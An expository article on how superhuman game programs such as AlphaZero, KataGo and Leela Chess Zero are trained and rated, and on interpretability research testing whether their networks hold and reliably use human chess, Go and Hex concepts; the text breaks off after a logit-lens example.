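# Superhuman performance without robust human concepts in narrow AI systems

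## How game programs become superhuman, and how strength is measured

The chess program Deep Blue beat the human world champion in 1997, and in 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the great Go players, by four games to one. Today's programs are stronger still, and professionals train with them daily. But some of them misjudge positions that a club player handles easily. The best-known example is KataGo, a Go program that anyone can download and that can play far above any professional. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a second program that was trained only to beat KataGo and that loses to amateurs. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo by luring it into losing a large group of stones that an amateur would have saved.

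### Stones, liberties and living groups

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, and they leave the board only when captured. The empty points next to a stone along the lines are its liberties. A lone stone has four liberties in the middle of the board, three on the edge, and two in the corner. Stones of the same color that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties, so two adjacent stones in open space have six. When the opponent fills the last liberty of a single stone or a group, the opponent captures it and removes all of its stones from the board.

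A group with a single liberty left is in atari, roughly Go's version of check. A lone White stone with Black stones on three sides is in atari, and a fourth Black stone captures it. White can try to escape by extending onto the last liberty. Sometimes this only leads to another atari, then another, and the chase zigzags across the board until the White stones reach the edge and are captured. Players call this a ladder, which *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) defines by that run of inescapable ataris. One White stone in the path of the zigzag, perhaps a dozen points away, saves the group, so judging a ladder requires following it across the board.

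Bigger fights turn on whether the opponent can capture a group at all. In this corner, X marks Black stones and dots mark empty points:

```
3   .  .  .  .  .
2   X  X  X  X  .
1   .  X  .  X  .
    A  B  C  D  E
```

Black's six stones enclose two separate points, A1 and C1, which players call eyes. Even if White fills every outside liberty, White cannot capture the group, because a White stone on A1 would have no liberties while the Black group would still have one at C1. The same is true if White plays at C1 first. White would have to fill both points at once, so a group with two eyes is permanently alive.

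If Black has no stone on B1 and White surrounds the corner, Black can live by playing B1 first, but if White plays there first, Black can never make two eyes. The group is then dead, even though it still has liberties and may stay on the board until the end of the game. A group without two eyes can still survive by capturing the stones around it first. In such a race, the number of liberties each side has and whose turn it is usually determine which group dies.

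At the end of a game of Go, each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White gets compensation for moving second, called komi, which is typically 7.5 points.

### The AlphaZero recipe

KataGo and its chess counterparts descend from AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues built at DeepMind and described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Earlier chess champions, such as Stockfish, scored positions using features written by hand, such as piece values, pawn structure and king safety. AlphaZero instead started with the rules and a neural network with random weights.

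The network takes a board position and returns a policy and a value. The policy gives a probability for each legal move. The value estimates who will win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The network produces both in a single pass, without trying out any moves. An engine combines this network with a search that the network guides.

The search grows a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each step is a visit (the literature also has "playout" and "simulation"). A visit starts from the current position and walks down the tree, at every point choosing the move with the highest score, until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the result feeds back into the averages along the path. In KataGo, Wu uses this score for a move:

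score = V + 1.1 · P · √(visits to all moves here) / (1 + N)

V is the average value of the positions the search has examined after the move, P is the probability the policy gives the move, and N is the number of times the search has visited it. The first part favors moves that have turned out well, while the second favors moves with a high policy probability and few visits so far. When the visits run out in a serious game, AlphaZero plays the most visited move.

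The search depends heavily on the policy. After 100 visits to a position, a move with policy 0.5 and 60 visits gets a bonus of about 0.09, while an untried move with policy 0.001 gets 0.011. Unless the favored move starts to look bad, the search will therefore leave the untried one alone for a long time, because the untried move's bonus grows only with the square root of the total visits to the position.

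Search also depends on the network's value estimates. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging over many positions lets the network's errors cancel, whereas the older style of chess search carries the largest error up to the top of the tree. This is plausible when the errors vary in direction from one position to the next. But if the network misjudges the same group in the same direction in every position down a line, averaging the estimates doesn't remove the error.

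Training data comes from self-play. AlphaZero played both sides of every game, spending 800 visits on each move, with random noise mixed into the policy at the top of the tree so that unlikely moves got an occasional trial. A finished game supplies two targets for each position in it: π, the share of visits that the search gave to each move, and z, the final result. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

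loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where v is the network's value, p(a) its policy for move a, and c a small constant. The first term pulls the value toward the actual result, the second pulls the policy toward the search's choices, and the third keeps the parameters small. Because the search looks ahead, its choices are usually better than the raw policy's. Copying them improves the network, the improved network guides a better search, and the cycle repeats.

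This loss has no term for liberties, eyes or king safety. The network learns whatever distinctions reduce its error on positions from its own games. A kind of position that almost never comes up in those games adds almost nothing to the error, however badly the network handles it.

The training method works very well on ordinary positions. AlphaZero started with random moves and played 44 million chess games in nine hours of training, on thousands of Google's specialized chips. It then lost none of 100 games to Stockfish, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. A separate run of 21 million Go games produced a network that won 60 of 100 games against an earlier version of AlphaGo Zero, its direct predecessor. The same method works for both games, but *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

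DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, so most outside research relies on open programs built the same way. The main ones are Leela Chess Zero, a chess program trained by volunteers, and KataGo, a Go program that Wu released in 2019 with its code and networks. KataGo's first long training run used 4.2 million games and took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. It required roughly a fiftieth of the computation behind ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, and produced a slightly stronger program.

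Wu also gave KataGo help that AlphaZero did not have. Its input marks stones that have one, two or three liberties, and stones that the opponent can capture in a ladder. Besides policy and value, the network learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board at the end. Predicting ownership amounts to predicting which groups will live and which will die. Wu added this prediction because a win or loss alone doesn't show where on the board the network went wrong.

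### What a rating measures

Strength in both games usually comes as an Elo rating, a number fitted to a player's results. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. For a player rated D points above the opponent,

win probability = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

An Elo gap of zero gives an expected score of 50 percent, 100 points give 64 percent, 200 give 76 and 400 give 91. The gap can also be calculated from match results. In one of Wu's matches, KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, just under 60 percent, which corresponds to a lead of 69 points, give or take 36.

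Placing KataGo on the human scale takes more guesswork, since professionals have rarely played it under serious conditions. Wang and colleagues chained several comparisons together. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, which they took to mean a win rate of at least 90 percent against the best human. Matches between engines then linked ELF to the first KataGo, and the first KataGo to the strongest well-tested network of 2022. Their estimates for that network, on a scale where the top human stood at 3845:

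| Visits per move | Estimated Elo | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | about 2738 | weak professional |
| 8 | about 3063 | within the world's top 500 |
| 512 | about 4500 | over 600 points above the top player |

By the formula, the gap in the last row means the best human would win about one in 44 even games. These figures are rough, but they show how much of the superhuman strength comes from the search. Without it, the network plays at a level that many humans reach.

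The chain of comparisons works only if strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. This holds well enough among ordinary opponents, but not for the program that Wang and colleagues trained against KataGo. Taken alone, its win rate against KataGo would put it about 600 points above KataGo, but its losses to amateurs put it below any professional, so no single rating can describe its strength.

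A rating is an average over the opponents a player has met and the positions reached in those games. AlphaZero's published ratings came from games among its own successive versions and one outside program each for chess, shogi and Go, so the range of opponents was narrow. Rare failures also barely change an average. Suppose an engine has a blind spot that makes it lose one extra game in ten thousand against an equal opponent. By the rating formula, its rating drops by 0.07 points, which is too little for any feasible match to detect. "Superhuman" here therefore means stronger than the best human players on average in ordinary games, but not necessarily in every position.

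### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

KataGo finally had a serious test against the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, in July 2026, when they played three games in Seoul. Shin played Black with a two-stone handicap, so he began with two stones on the board and White's komi was reduced to half a point. This gave him a starting advantage of about 18 points. The Korea Times reported that Shin won 2–1, the first official series win by a human over KataGo under such conditions.

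He lost the first game on July 17, resigning after 245 moves. KataGo's second move, an odd approach to a corner stone, unsettled him. Son, a reporter for Korea JoongAng Daily, quotes him as saying that the move made a month of preparation useless. Two days later he won by 4.5 points. He steered the opening into a standard sequence of more than 50 moves that he had memorized, which settled a quarter of the board. In the middle game he cut a large White group in two and came out ahead in the fight. On July 21 he won the third game by 11.5 points, mostly by building territory and avoiding trouble.

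Shin played ordinary Go extremely well. He had studied KataGo for months, and his choice of opening took advantage of the human ability to memorize long sequences. But the accounts describe territory, timing and a well-judged cut, and show no sign of the trap from 2023.

Before the match, some analysts thought Shin might need as many as six stones, which now looks far too high. Three games are a small sample for judging the engine's lead, however, and the conditions held KataGo back. It had 20 seconds a move, enough for a reported 26,000 variations, while Shin had five hours. It also could not compute during his turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The American Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed after the match by Lantz in *go lives*, thinks the organizers had also turned down KataGo's handicap mode, a setting that makes it play more aggressively when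 it gives stones. Morse says that FineArt, another top engine, wins about 90 percent of its casual two-stone games against professionals, though the professionals get only a minute a move.

Morse does not believe that Shin could have made a close game of it as Black without komi and with no extra stone, though his calculation from the third game suggests it was possible. Shin gave up only about 7 of his 18.5 points in that game, close to the 7.5 that fair komi is worth. Morse attributes the margin partly to KataGo's tame settings.

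Before the match, Shin told reporters that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", but that he expected to have the advantage with a three-stone handicap. He had never beaten a comparable engine in practice, even with two stones, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. After winning, he still would not claim that he could do it consistently.

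The fairest reading is probably a lead of around two stones under these conditions. Even a modest lead on the board can accompany a gap of 600 Elo points, because Elo ratings depend on how often a player wins, not by how much. A player who reliably finished half a point ahead would win every game, and the rating gap would be enormous.

### Concepts and robust concepts

Here, a concept is a distinction that humans draw and name between positions, such as king safety in chess or a living group in Go. A concept is robust when it guides correct play across all the cases it covers, including rare ones. A beginner may be slow to count liberties, the empty points around a group, but the beginner's grasp of them is robust because counting works the same way for three stones as for forty, and for a straight line as for a ring.

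Asking whether a program "has" a concept runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

A network represents a concept if its internal activations vary with that concept, so that someone with access to them could, for example, tell a safe king from an exposed one. Researchers test for this with probes, which are small models trained to read a concept from those activations. For KataGo, the answer is trivial for small liberty counts, because Wu put them into the input, but the network has to compute whether a sprawling group lives.

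A network can contain information about a concept without using it to choose a move. For example, a probe might recover king safety perfectly from activations that affect neither the policy nor the value output. To test whether the network uses the concept, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes in the way the concept implies, or compare what the network represents with the moves it plays.

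A Go network could represent living groups, use that representation to choose its moves, and be right in nearly every position that self-play produces, yet rely on a shortcut that fails on an unusual shape. The fault would barely affect its rating, and more games of the usual kind would be unlikely to reveal it because such shapes rarely occur in them. Finding it requires someone to search for these positions deliberately or train a program to do so.

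## Looking for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero

Nothing in AlphaZero's training refers to human chess concepts, so its network could easily have learned to rate positions by features that no player would recognize. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used probes to look for human concepts in the network's activations, and found that simple formulas could recover many of them. Most of the team worked at DeepMind and Google Brain, and former world champion Vladimir Kramnik was a co-author.

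### How the probes work

The network in their study has 20 layers. A position enters as a stack of 8-by-8 grids that mark where each kind of piece stands. Each layer turns its input into 16,384 numbers called activations, 256 for each square. After the last layer, two small output stages compute the policy and the value. A layer combines information only from nearby squares, so the network needs several layers to work out what a bishop attacks at the far end of a diagonal.

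For the probes, a concept is any function that takes a position and returns a number. One example is the bishop pair, which means having both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, usually a small advantage:

c(position) = 1 if the side to move has both bishops, and 0 otherwise

Other concepts run along a scale. Mobility, for instance, is a score that depends on how many squares a side's pieces attack.

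Chess suits this method because programmers have spent decades writing such functions. McGrath and colleagues took one set from the handwritten evaluation in Stockfish 8, which combines sub-scores for material, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns, space and other features into a total score. They then wrote 116 concepts of their own, including forks, pins, open files and many details of pawn structure.

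The researchers drew 100,000 games at random from ChessBase, a large archive of human games. They computed every concept for the positions in those games, ran the same positions through the network, and recorded the activations at each layer. They repeated this with copies of the network saved at different points in its million-step training run.

A probe then tries to predict one concept from one layer of one saved copy:

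estimate = w · z + b

Here z is the list of 16,384 activations, w holds a weight for each of them, and b is a constant. For yes-or-no concepts, the result also passes through the function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b to minimize

(1/N) Σ (estimate − c)² + λ Σ |wᵢ| + λ |b|

over N training positions, up to 100,000 of them. The first term is the average squared error. The second makes every nonzero weight cost something, so the probe ends up using only a few activations. Without this penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights could fit noise, or build the concept itself out of raw piece locations.

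The bishop pair is a good test of the penalty's effect because the input already contains the answer. A probe could give a weight of 1 to each of the 64 inputs that mark the player's bishops, and set b to −1.5. The sum would then be positive for two bishops and negative for one. Since two bishops nearly always stand on opposite colors, this probe would classify almost every position correctly. But with λ at 0.01, the lower of the two values that McGrath and colleagues tried for yes-or-no concepts, the penalty alone would be about 0.66, while a probe that ignored the board and always answered 0.5 would have a total loss of only 0.25.

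Suppose that in some layer a single activation is 4 when the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. A weight of 1 on that activation, with b at −2, gives estimates of 0.88 and 0.12, and the total loss falls to about 0.04. The probe succeeds because a single activation represents the concept. A layer can make information from the input much easier to read, though it can't add information that the input lacks. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, points out that in McGrath and colleagues' plots the bishop pair is clearest very late in training, in the middle to late layers.

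The team scored each probe on positions it had not seen, 30,000 of them for a typical concept. For concepts on a scale, the score is

r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A score of 1 means the probe predicts the concept perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the average value. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers used equal numbers of positive and negative positions and calculated the score as twice the probe's share of correct answers, minus one. A probe that is right 90 percent of the time scores 0.8, and random guessing scores 0 on average.

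### What the network encodes, and when

The broadest concept on the list is Stockfish's total score, which combines all the others. Early in training, the probes can hardly predict it. Their accuracy begins to rise after 16,000 steps. From 64,000 steps on, once the position has passed through ten layers, a weighted sum of a small fraction of the activations accounts for more than three quarters of the variation (r² > 0.75) in this human-designed score, which the network was never given.

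Tactical concepts build up over the layers. For example, probes of deeper layers predict more accurately whether the opponent could give checkmate immediately if the player skipped a turn. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network itself calculates at least one move ahead before any search begins. Probes also predict well whether a player can capture the opponent's queen.

The probe score peaks in an early layer and then falls sharply for some concepts, including Stockfish's evaluations of threats, material and imbalance (a comparison of which piece types each side has). The network may use these concepts as intermediate results and then discard them, or it may re-encode them in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover, and the probe results don't distinguish between these explanations.

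A few concepts hardly show up at all. Probes are poor at counting the pawns on squares of the same color as those used by a player's only bishop, and pawn concepts make up a disproportionate share of the failures. The penalty may be partly responsible, since there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces and the probe needs more activations to track them. By contrast, a simple count of one side's pieces is trivial to read at every layer, including the input.

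McGrath and colleagues also looked at how the concepts relate to the value output. They left the activations aside and predicted the value directly from the concept scores:

predicted value = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Fitting this formula to successive copies of the network shows which concepts go along with a high value at each stage. When the only inputs were the differences in piece counts, the weights settled close to conventional piece values. Together with the probe scores, the results give a rough timetable:

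| Training steps | Change in the network |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | Material begins to predict the value |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | Standard opening moves come to dominate the policy |
| About 32,000 | Many probe scores start to rise; king safety, threats and mobility begin to predict the value |
| 64,000 | r² for Stockfish's total score exceeds 0.75 after ten layers |
| 128,000 | Piece values are near the conventional ones; the total-score probe levels off |

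Kramnik arrived at a similar order by watching games. Before he had seen any of the measurements, the team had copies of AlphaZero from different stages of training play each other and gave him 100 random games from each pairing. He thought the copy from 16,000 steps lost to the one from 32,000 because it misjudged material in complicated positions. The main difference he saw between the 32,000-step and 64,000-step copies was in king safety. This is one expert's impression, but it is useful because it comes from the program's play rather than the probes.

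The concepts also seem to depend little on chance differences between training runs. When the team probed a second run, its plots matched those of the first. But the runs differed in how they answered the Ruy Lopez opening. Two of four put more than 85 percent of their policy on the traditional reply, a pawn move, while the other two put about 90 percent on a knight move known as the Berlin defense. Theory rates the two replies about equally, so little in self-play would push a run toward one over the other.

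### What a high probe score leaves open

As controls, McGrath and colleagues trained probes on the raw input, to see how much each layer adds, and trained others to predict random numbers attached to the positions, to check that probes could not fit arbitrary values. They used the same human positions throughout, so any change in score from one copy of the network to the next must come from the network.

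These controls address overfitting, but not correlations between concepts. Positions where a player still has both bishops tend to come from earlier in the game, when more pieces are on the board. If 70 percent of positions with the bishop pair had more than 20 pieces, compared with 30 percent of those without it, a probe that used only the number of pieces would be right 70 percent of the time and score 0.4. Testing on new positions would not expose this, because the same correlation holds in other human games. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a concept from something correlated with it.

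A concept may also be readable from the network without influencing its play. The formula for the value can't show whether it does, because the formula too captures only correlations. A network that never computed mobility could still prefer positions with high mobility if it responded to something closely related.

Testing a concept by intervention is awkward in chess because changing one concept in a position can change another. Suppose a queen is shielding its king from a rook that can capture the queen. To test the effect of "the opponent can capture the queen", an experimenter might move the queen to safety, but this also puts the king in check. Changing the network's activations directly avoids this problem, but it may put the network in a state that no real position would produce, in which case its output means little.

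The score is also an average over ordinary human games, so rare failures barely change it, just as they barely change a rating. If an unusual configuration occurs once in 10,000 positions, a test set of 30,000 contains about three examples, and getting all three wrong lowers the score on a yes-or-no concept by 0.0002. A concept can therefore be almost perfectly readable overall and still fail in the kind of position an adversary would look for.

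Low scores are hard to interpret too. The network may lack the concept, spread it over too many activations for a sparse probe, or weight its components differently from the programmers who wrote the function. McGrath and colleagues found a clear case of different weighting when they examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position far higher than Stockfish did, and White could capture Black's queen in all 12. Many of these positions were halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's scoring function can leave out a pending capture because Stockfish keeps searching until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search doesn't guarantee this, so its network's evaluation has to include the capture. The network seems to encode something close to Stockfish's evaluation, but adapted to a different kind of search.

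### Concepts that human players lack

A probe of this kind can find only concepts that somebody has already written down. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for concepts that human experts don't yet have. PNAS published the work in April 2025.

Schut and colleagues also treated a concept as a set of weights on the activations, which they call a concept vector. A position scores high on the vector when the concept applies. They had no human labels to fit, so they used contrasting lines of play from AlphaZero's search. From a given position, the search selects one line and rejects others. Schut and colleagues looked for the sparsest vector that scores positions along the selected line above those along a rejected one. This is a convex optimization problem, so a solution that no small change can improve is also the best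 one overall.

The procedure can find a vector for almost any pair of lines, so most of the effort goes into filtering out the useless ones. One filter tests whether a concept can be taught. The researchers trained an earlier, weaker AlphaZero network (the student) on positions that score high on the vector, using the moves of the stronger network (the teacher) as the answers. They then tested the student on new positions of the same kind. A concept passed if the student agreed with the teacher more often than a student trained on unrelated positions did.

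The other filter tests for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations on AlphaZero's own games and on human games, and found the main directions in which each set varies. They counted a vector as new if they could reconstruct it better from the directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This is a reasonable test of whether a pattern is unusual in human play, though a grandmaster may understand an idea well and seldom get a chance to use it.

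Four top grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts that passed both filters. They attempted a set of puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four scored higher on the new puzzles than on the first set.

That is encouraging, but four players is a small sample. If the lessons had no effect and each player were equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would still improve one time in 16. The study also had no comparison group that solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's solutions in between, so some of the gain could come from practice with an unfamiliar type of puzzle or from an easier second set. And because AlphaZero's choice counted as the right answer, a player could gain points by getting a sense of which moves it tends to choose.

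The study makes it plausible that strong players can learn something from these concepts in a short time, but it doesn't reliably estimate how much or show that they win more games afterwards. The puzzles also came from positions that score especially high on the concept vector, where the idea is clearest. Doing well on them is therefore weak evidence that the player, or the network, would recognize the concept in an unusual position.

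### Tracing features in Leela Chess Zero

More recent work comes closer to showing how a network uses its concepts. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a Leela Chess Zero network that plays at grandmaster level without search. The network is a transformer, so a single layer can pass information between any two squares.

They did not begin with a list of concepts. For each component of the network, they trained a simplified replacement that reproduces the component's output as a sum of a few "features", chosen from a large stock. They looked at the squares where a feature was most active, guessed what it stood for, and wrote the guess down as a rule that a program could check. Precision is then the share of the feature's activations where the rule holds. Recall is the share of cases covered by the rule in which the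 feature is active. Some of the results:

| What the feature seems to mark | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| An enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| A square that the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| A check that will cost the player a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A threat of checkmate by the opponent's queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |

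The features for pieces and their moves match human concepts almost exactly, while the tactical ones match much less well. The last feature in the table does not activate in nine out of ten positions that fit its rule. Lin and colleagues attribute the low recall to splitting, in which several narrow features each cover part of what a human would regard as one concept. They could well be right, and the other features may cover the remaining cases. But the features could also miss some cases altogether, and scores for one feature at a time would not reveal this.

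The features do make intervention easier. Lin and colleagues subtract a feature's contribution, run the rest of the network, and measure how much the probability of a given move rises or falls. By repeating this for many features, and measuring how features affect one another, they map the steps that lead to a move.

Their main example is a position where White can capture a pawn on h7 with the queen and give checkmate. The network gives this move a probability of only 28.8 percent. A pawn capture that also gives check gets 35.8 percent, and a different queen capture gets 26.1 percent. The map shows that the network uses information about both the bishop supporting the queen's attack and the black rook defending the area. Lin and colleagues trace the checkmate's low probability to features that put too much weight on defensive duties connected with White's pawn on g2, which don't matter if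 the game is about to end.

A beginner who spots the mate would play it without worrying about the g2 pawn, so this is a small example of a network that has the right information and still ranks the moves badly. It is limited evidence, because Lin and colleagues chose the position as an illustration and describe the defensive features as a possible source of the error. In play, search would almost certainly correct the error, because it would visit a move with a policy probability of nearly 30 percent very early and find the checkmate.

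Where a network handles a concept can also depend on its input. Litman studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players and takes the player's rating as an input. He disabled its attention heads, the parts that pass information between squares, one at a time and measured how much a move's score changed. For knight forks of the king and queen, raising the rating input from 700 to 2500 shifted the average location of the important heads 0.88 layers deeper, even though the weights stayed the same. A statement such as "this network computes forks in layer four" may therefore hold only for the setting tested.

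### Testing concepts on near misses

McGrath and colleagues sampled their test positions at random from human games, and Lin and colleagues also checked their rules on random positions. A harder test is to look for positions that closely resemble the typical cases but call for a different answer. Press and Golubev (2026) built such a test in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*. They wanted short explanations for an engine's choice of move and did not look inside the engine, but their test would suit any claim that a person or system has grasped a concept.

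They began with 100 positions from master games in which the best move keeps a modest advantage and another move loses it. Stockfish 18 played out several continuations after each of the two moves. Positions that follow the best move and keep the advantage are positives, and those that follow the weaker move are negatives. An explanation, or motif, is a short piece of code that should return "true" for the positives and "false" for the negatives.

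Many worthless motifs pass that test. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the two groups perfectly, though the pawn had little to do with who stood better. Press and Golubev therefore added nearby negatives. They took a line that begins with the best move and replaced a good move later in the line with a weaker one that loses the advantage. The resulting board looks much like the positives and still has the pawn on d6, so the pawn no longer separates the two groups.

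A motif's score is the lowest of its accuracies on the positives, the negatives and the nearby negatives. A motif that gets every positive and negative right but every nearby negative wrong scores zero, although it is correct on two thirds of the positions. An average like the ones used for probes would have given it a respectable score.

Press and Golubev asked eight large language models to propose motifs directly, and the models' average scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.17. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored lowest. One of its motifs checked whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's was on a5. This motif fitted all the examples the model had seen but failed on every nearby negative.

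Their own method, BinProp, first has the model build a general collection of motifs. The model proposes one motif at a time, and a program tests it on 200,000 positions, half winning for the player to move and half losing. A motif stays in the collection if it holds more often in the winning positions than in the losing ones, by more than one percentage point, and does not largely duplicate a better motif. For example, "the player to move is ahead in material" holds in 61.5 percent of the winning positions and 5.5 percent of the losing ones. To explain a particular move, BinProp picks the motifs that best separate the examples for that move, giving more weight to those that are useful in general. All eight models improved with BinProp, and Fable 5 went from last place to first with a score of 0.296.

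Even this score is below the average of about 0.35 that random answers would get. Random answers would be right on roughly half of each group, and the worst of the three groups would usually fall somewhat below half. The discovered motifs score lower because the positions within a group are similar, so a motif that fails on one tends to fail on most of them. BinProp clearly improves on asking a model directly, but its explanations still regularly fail on close variations of the position they are meant to explain.

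Chess masters only mildly preferred BinProp's explanations. Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two methods without knowing which was which, and chose BinProp's in 59.9 percent of 232 responses (95 percent confidence interval, 48.5 to 70.9). Press and Golubev report that the method also finds useful motifs in Go, draughts and shogi without further tuning. In every game, the motifs describe what distinguishes good positions from bad ones, but the engine may have chosen its move on a quite different basis.

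## Concepts a network holds but does not use reliably

A probe can show that a network's activations encode a concept, but not that the network uses the concept to choose moves. The most direct test of that is a position where a player must apply the concept to find the right move. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, built such positions for the board game Hex and compared the results with those of probes on the same program.

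### Bridges and dead cells in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on the hexagonal cells of a diamond-shaped board, which was 9 by 9 in this study. Players never move or capture pieces. Black wins by connecting the top edge to the bottom with an unbroken chain, and White wins by connecting left to right. Draws are impossible, and Black, who moves first, wins with perfect play.

A chain that grows one neighboring cell at a time is easy to block, so players learn to leave gaps that the opponent can't exploit. The simplest is the bridge:

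```
.   X   a   .
  .   b   X   .
```

X marks Black's pieces. The empty cells a and b each touch both pieces, so if White fills one, Black can fill the other. The two pieces are therefore effectively connected.

The program in the study follows the AlphaZero method, with an eight-layer network and 64 visits per move. As Black, it won 92 percent of its games against MoHex, a conventional program that plays perfectly on boards of this size. The program is strong but imperfect, since a perfect player would have won every one of those games.

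Lovering and colleagues chose nine patterns that human players learn, including the bridge. For each pattern they generated 2,500 boards, some with the pattern and some with the same pieces scattered at random, and trained linear probes on every layer to tell the two kinds apart. As a control, they scrambled all the boards by moving the contents of each cell to a fixed new cell. A scrambled board contains the same information as the original, but its bridges no longer connect anything. If probes do much better on the real boards than on the scrambled ones, the network's activations must be organized around the actual game.

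The behavioral tests use 100 boards for each pattern. In a bridge test, one of Black's two pieces already connects to the top edge and the other to the bottom, so the bridge is the only gap left in Black's chain. White has a nearly complete chain that crosses the same gap. White plays a, and Black must reply at b, because any other move lets White win.

The positions have to be forced in this way because AlphaZero's training gives no extra reward for winning quickly. When Lovering and colleagues left White without a threat, the program passed the test less often because it sometimes chose a slower way to win.

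By the end of training, the program could use all seven helpful patterns to win. The other two patterns mark cells that neither player should fill. A dead cell cannot affect the result, whoever takes it, and a captured cell is one that its owner can make dead if the opponent plays there. Probes could detect these two patterns in the network, though less clearly than the others, but the program filled such cells in 25 percent of the tests.

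The program does not always act on what the network represents, but this is not necessarily a mistake. From one winning position, it took more moves than it needed in 49 of 100 continuations. Lovering and colleagues point out that a wasted move does not change the result when the game is already won. Nothing in the program's training would have taught it to avoid the extra moves.

Lovering and colleagues also tested copies of the program saved at different points in training. The engine began to pass the behavioral tests about halfway through. The network's own policy caught up later. The engine's test results also began to improve before the probe results did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that search discovers a concept first and the network then acquires it by learning to copy the search's choices.

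The bridge test shows how this could happen. If Black ignores White's threat, White wins on the next move, so the search can reach the end of the game and use the actual result instead of the network's estimate. Search can therefore find b even if the network has no concept of a bridge. Each time search finds b, the policy gets another example to copy.

For the same reason, passing a test is limited evidence that the program uses the pattern being tested. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that a program could pass every test of a helpful pattern just by blocking any chain that is about to win. Pass rates differed slightly between patterns, which suggests that the patterns matter too. But the researchers did not change the network's activations to see whether its moves changed, so they did not establish that the program plays b because its network represents the bridge.

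### Signs of look-ahead in Leela's network

Interventions of that kind are more advanced in chess. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues studied a Leela Chess Zero network with its search switched off and found signs that it looks ahead within a single pass. They used tactical puzzles with one winning line, made up of the player's move, the opponent's reply, and the player's next move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2026) summarizes three kinds of evidence from that work, then tests where the look-ahead fails.

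Some of the evidence comes from swapping activations between two versions of a puzzle. The network has a separate set of 768 activations for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each puzzle, such as removing a piece, that greatly affected this network's answer but barely affected a weaker network's. They ran the network on both versions and copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original. Copying the activations for the square where the follow-up move would land had an unusually large effect on the probability of the correct first move. The network was therefore using information about a move that could come only after the opponent's reply.

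Jenner and colleagues also found attention heads that carry information from the landing square of the follow-up back to the landing square of the first move. Each head has 4,096 entries, one for every pair of squares. In one head, zeroing the single entry for those two squares had an outsized effect on the correct move.

Probes provide the remaining evidence. They could predict the follow-up move's landing square, and then its starting square, from the activations at the first move's landing square.

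Sandmann and colleagues used the same network, which has 15 layers and about 95 million parameters. On its own, it was strong but far from superhuman, with a rating of about 2,270 in their tournament and between 2,100 and 2,310 against other programs on the website Lichess.

### Reading a move from every layer

Each layer of the network adds its result to a running total of activations, and the policy stage takes the final total as input. Sandmann and colleagues use a technique called the logit lens to find which move the network favors after an earlier layer. To test layer 6, for example, they set everything that the later layers would add to zero, keep the steps that rescale the activations, and feed the result into the policy stage, which returns a probability for every legal move. Unlike a probe, the logit lens has no parameters to train, so it cannot learn to solve the puzzle itself.

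Sandmann and colleagues had the readouts play against one another. Their playing strength rose with depth, from 351 before the first layer to 993 at layer 5, 1,082 at layer 10 and 1,670 at layer 13. The full network, whose layers are numbered 0 to 14, reached 2,268. In one puzzle, the early layers favored captures, the middle layers favored checks, and only the last two chose the winning knight sacrifice.

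In other puzzles the winning move led in an earlier layer and then lost its place. In one, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and deliver mate on the next move. The readouts give this capture the following probabilities:

| Readout | Probability of the winning move |
|---|---|
| Layer 10 | 59.3% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% |
| Final output | 5.8% |

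The final output favors retreating the queen to c8, with a probability of 37 percent. That move loses.

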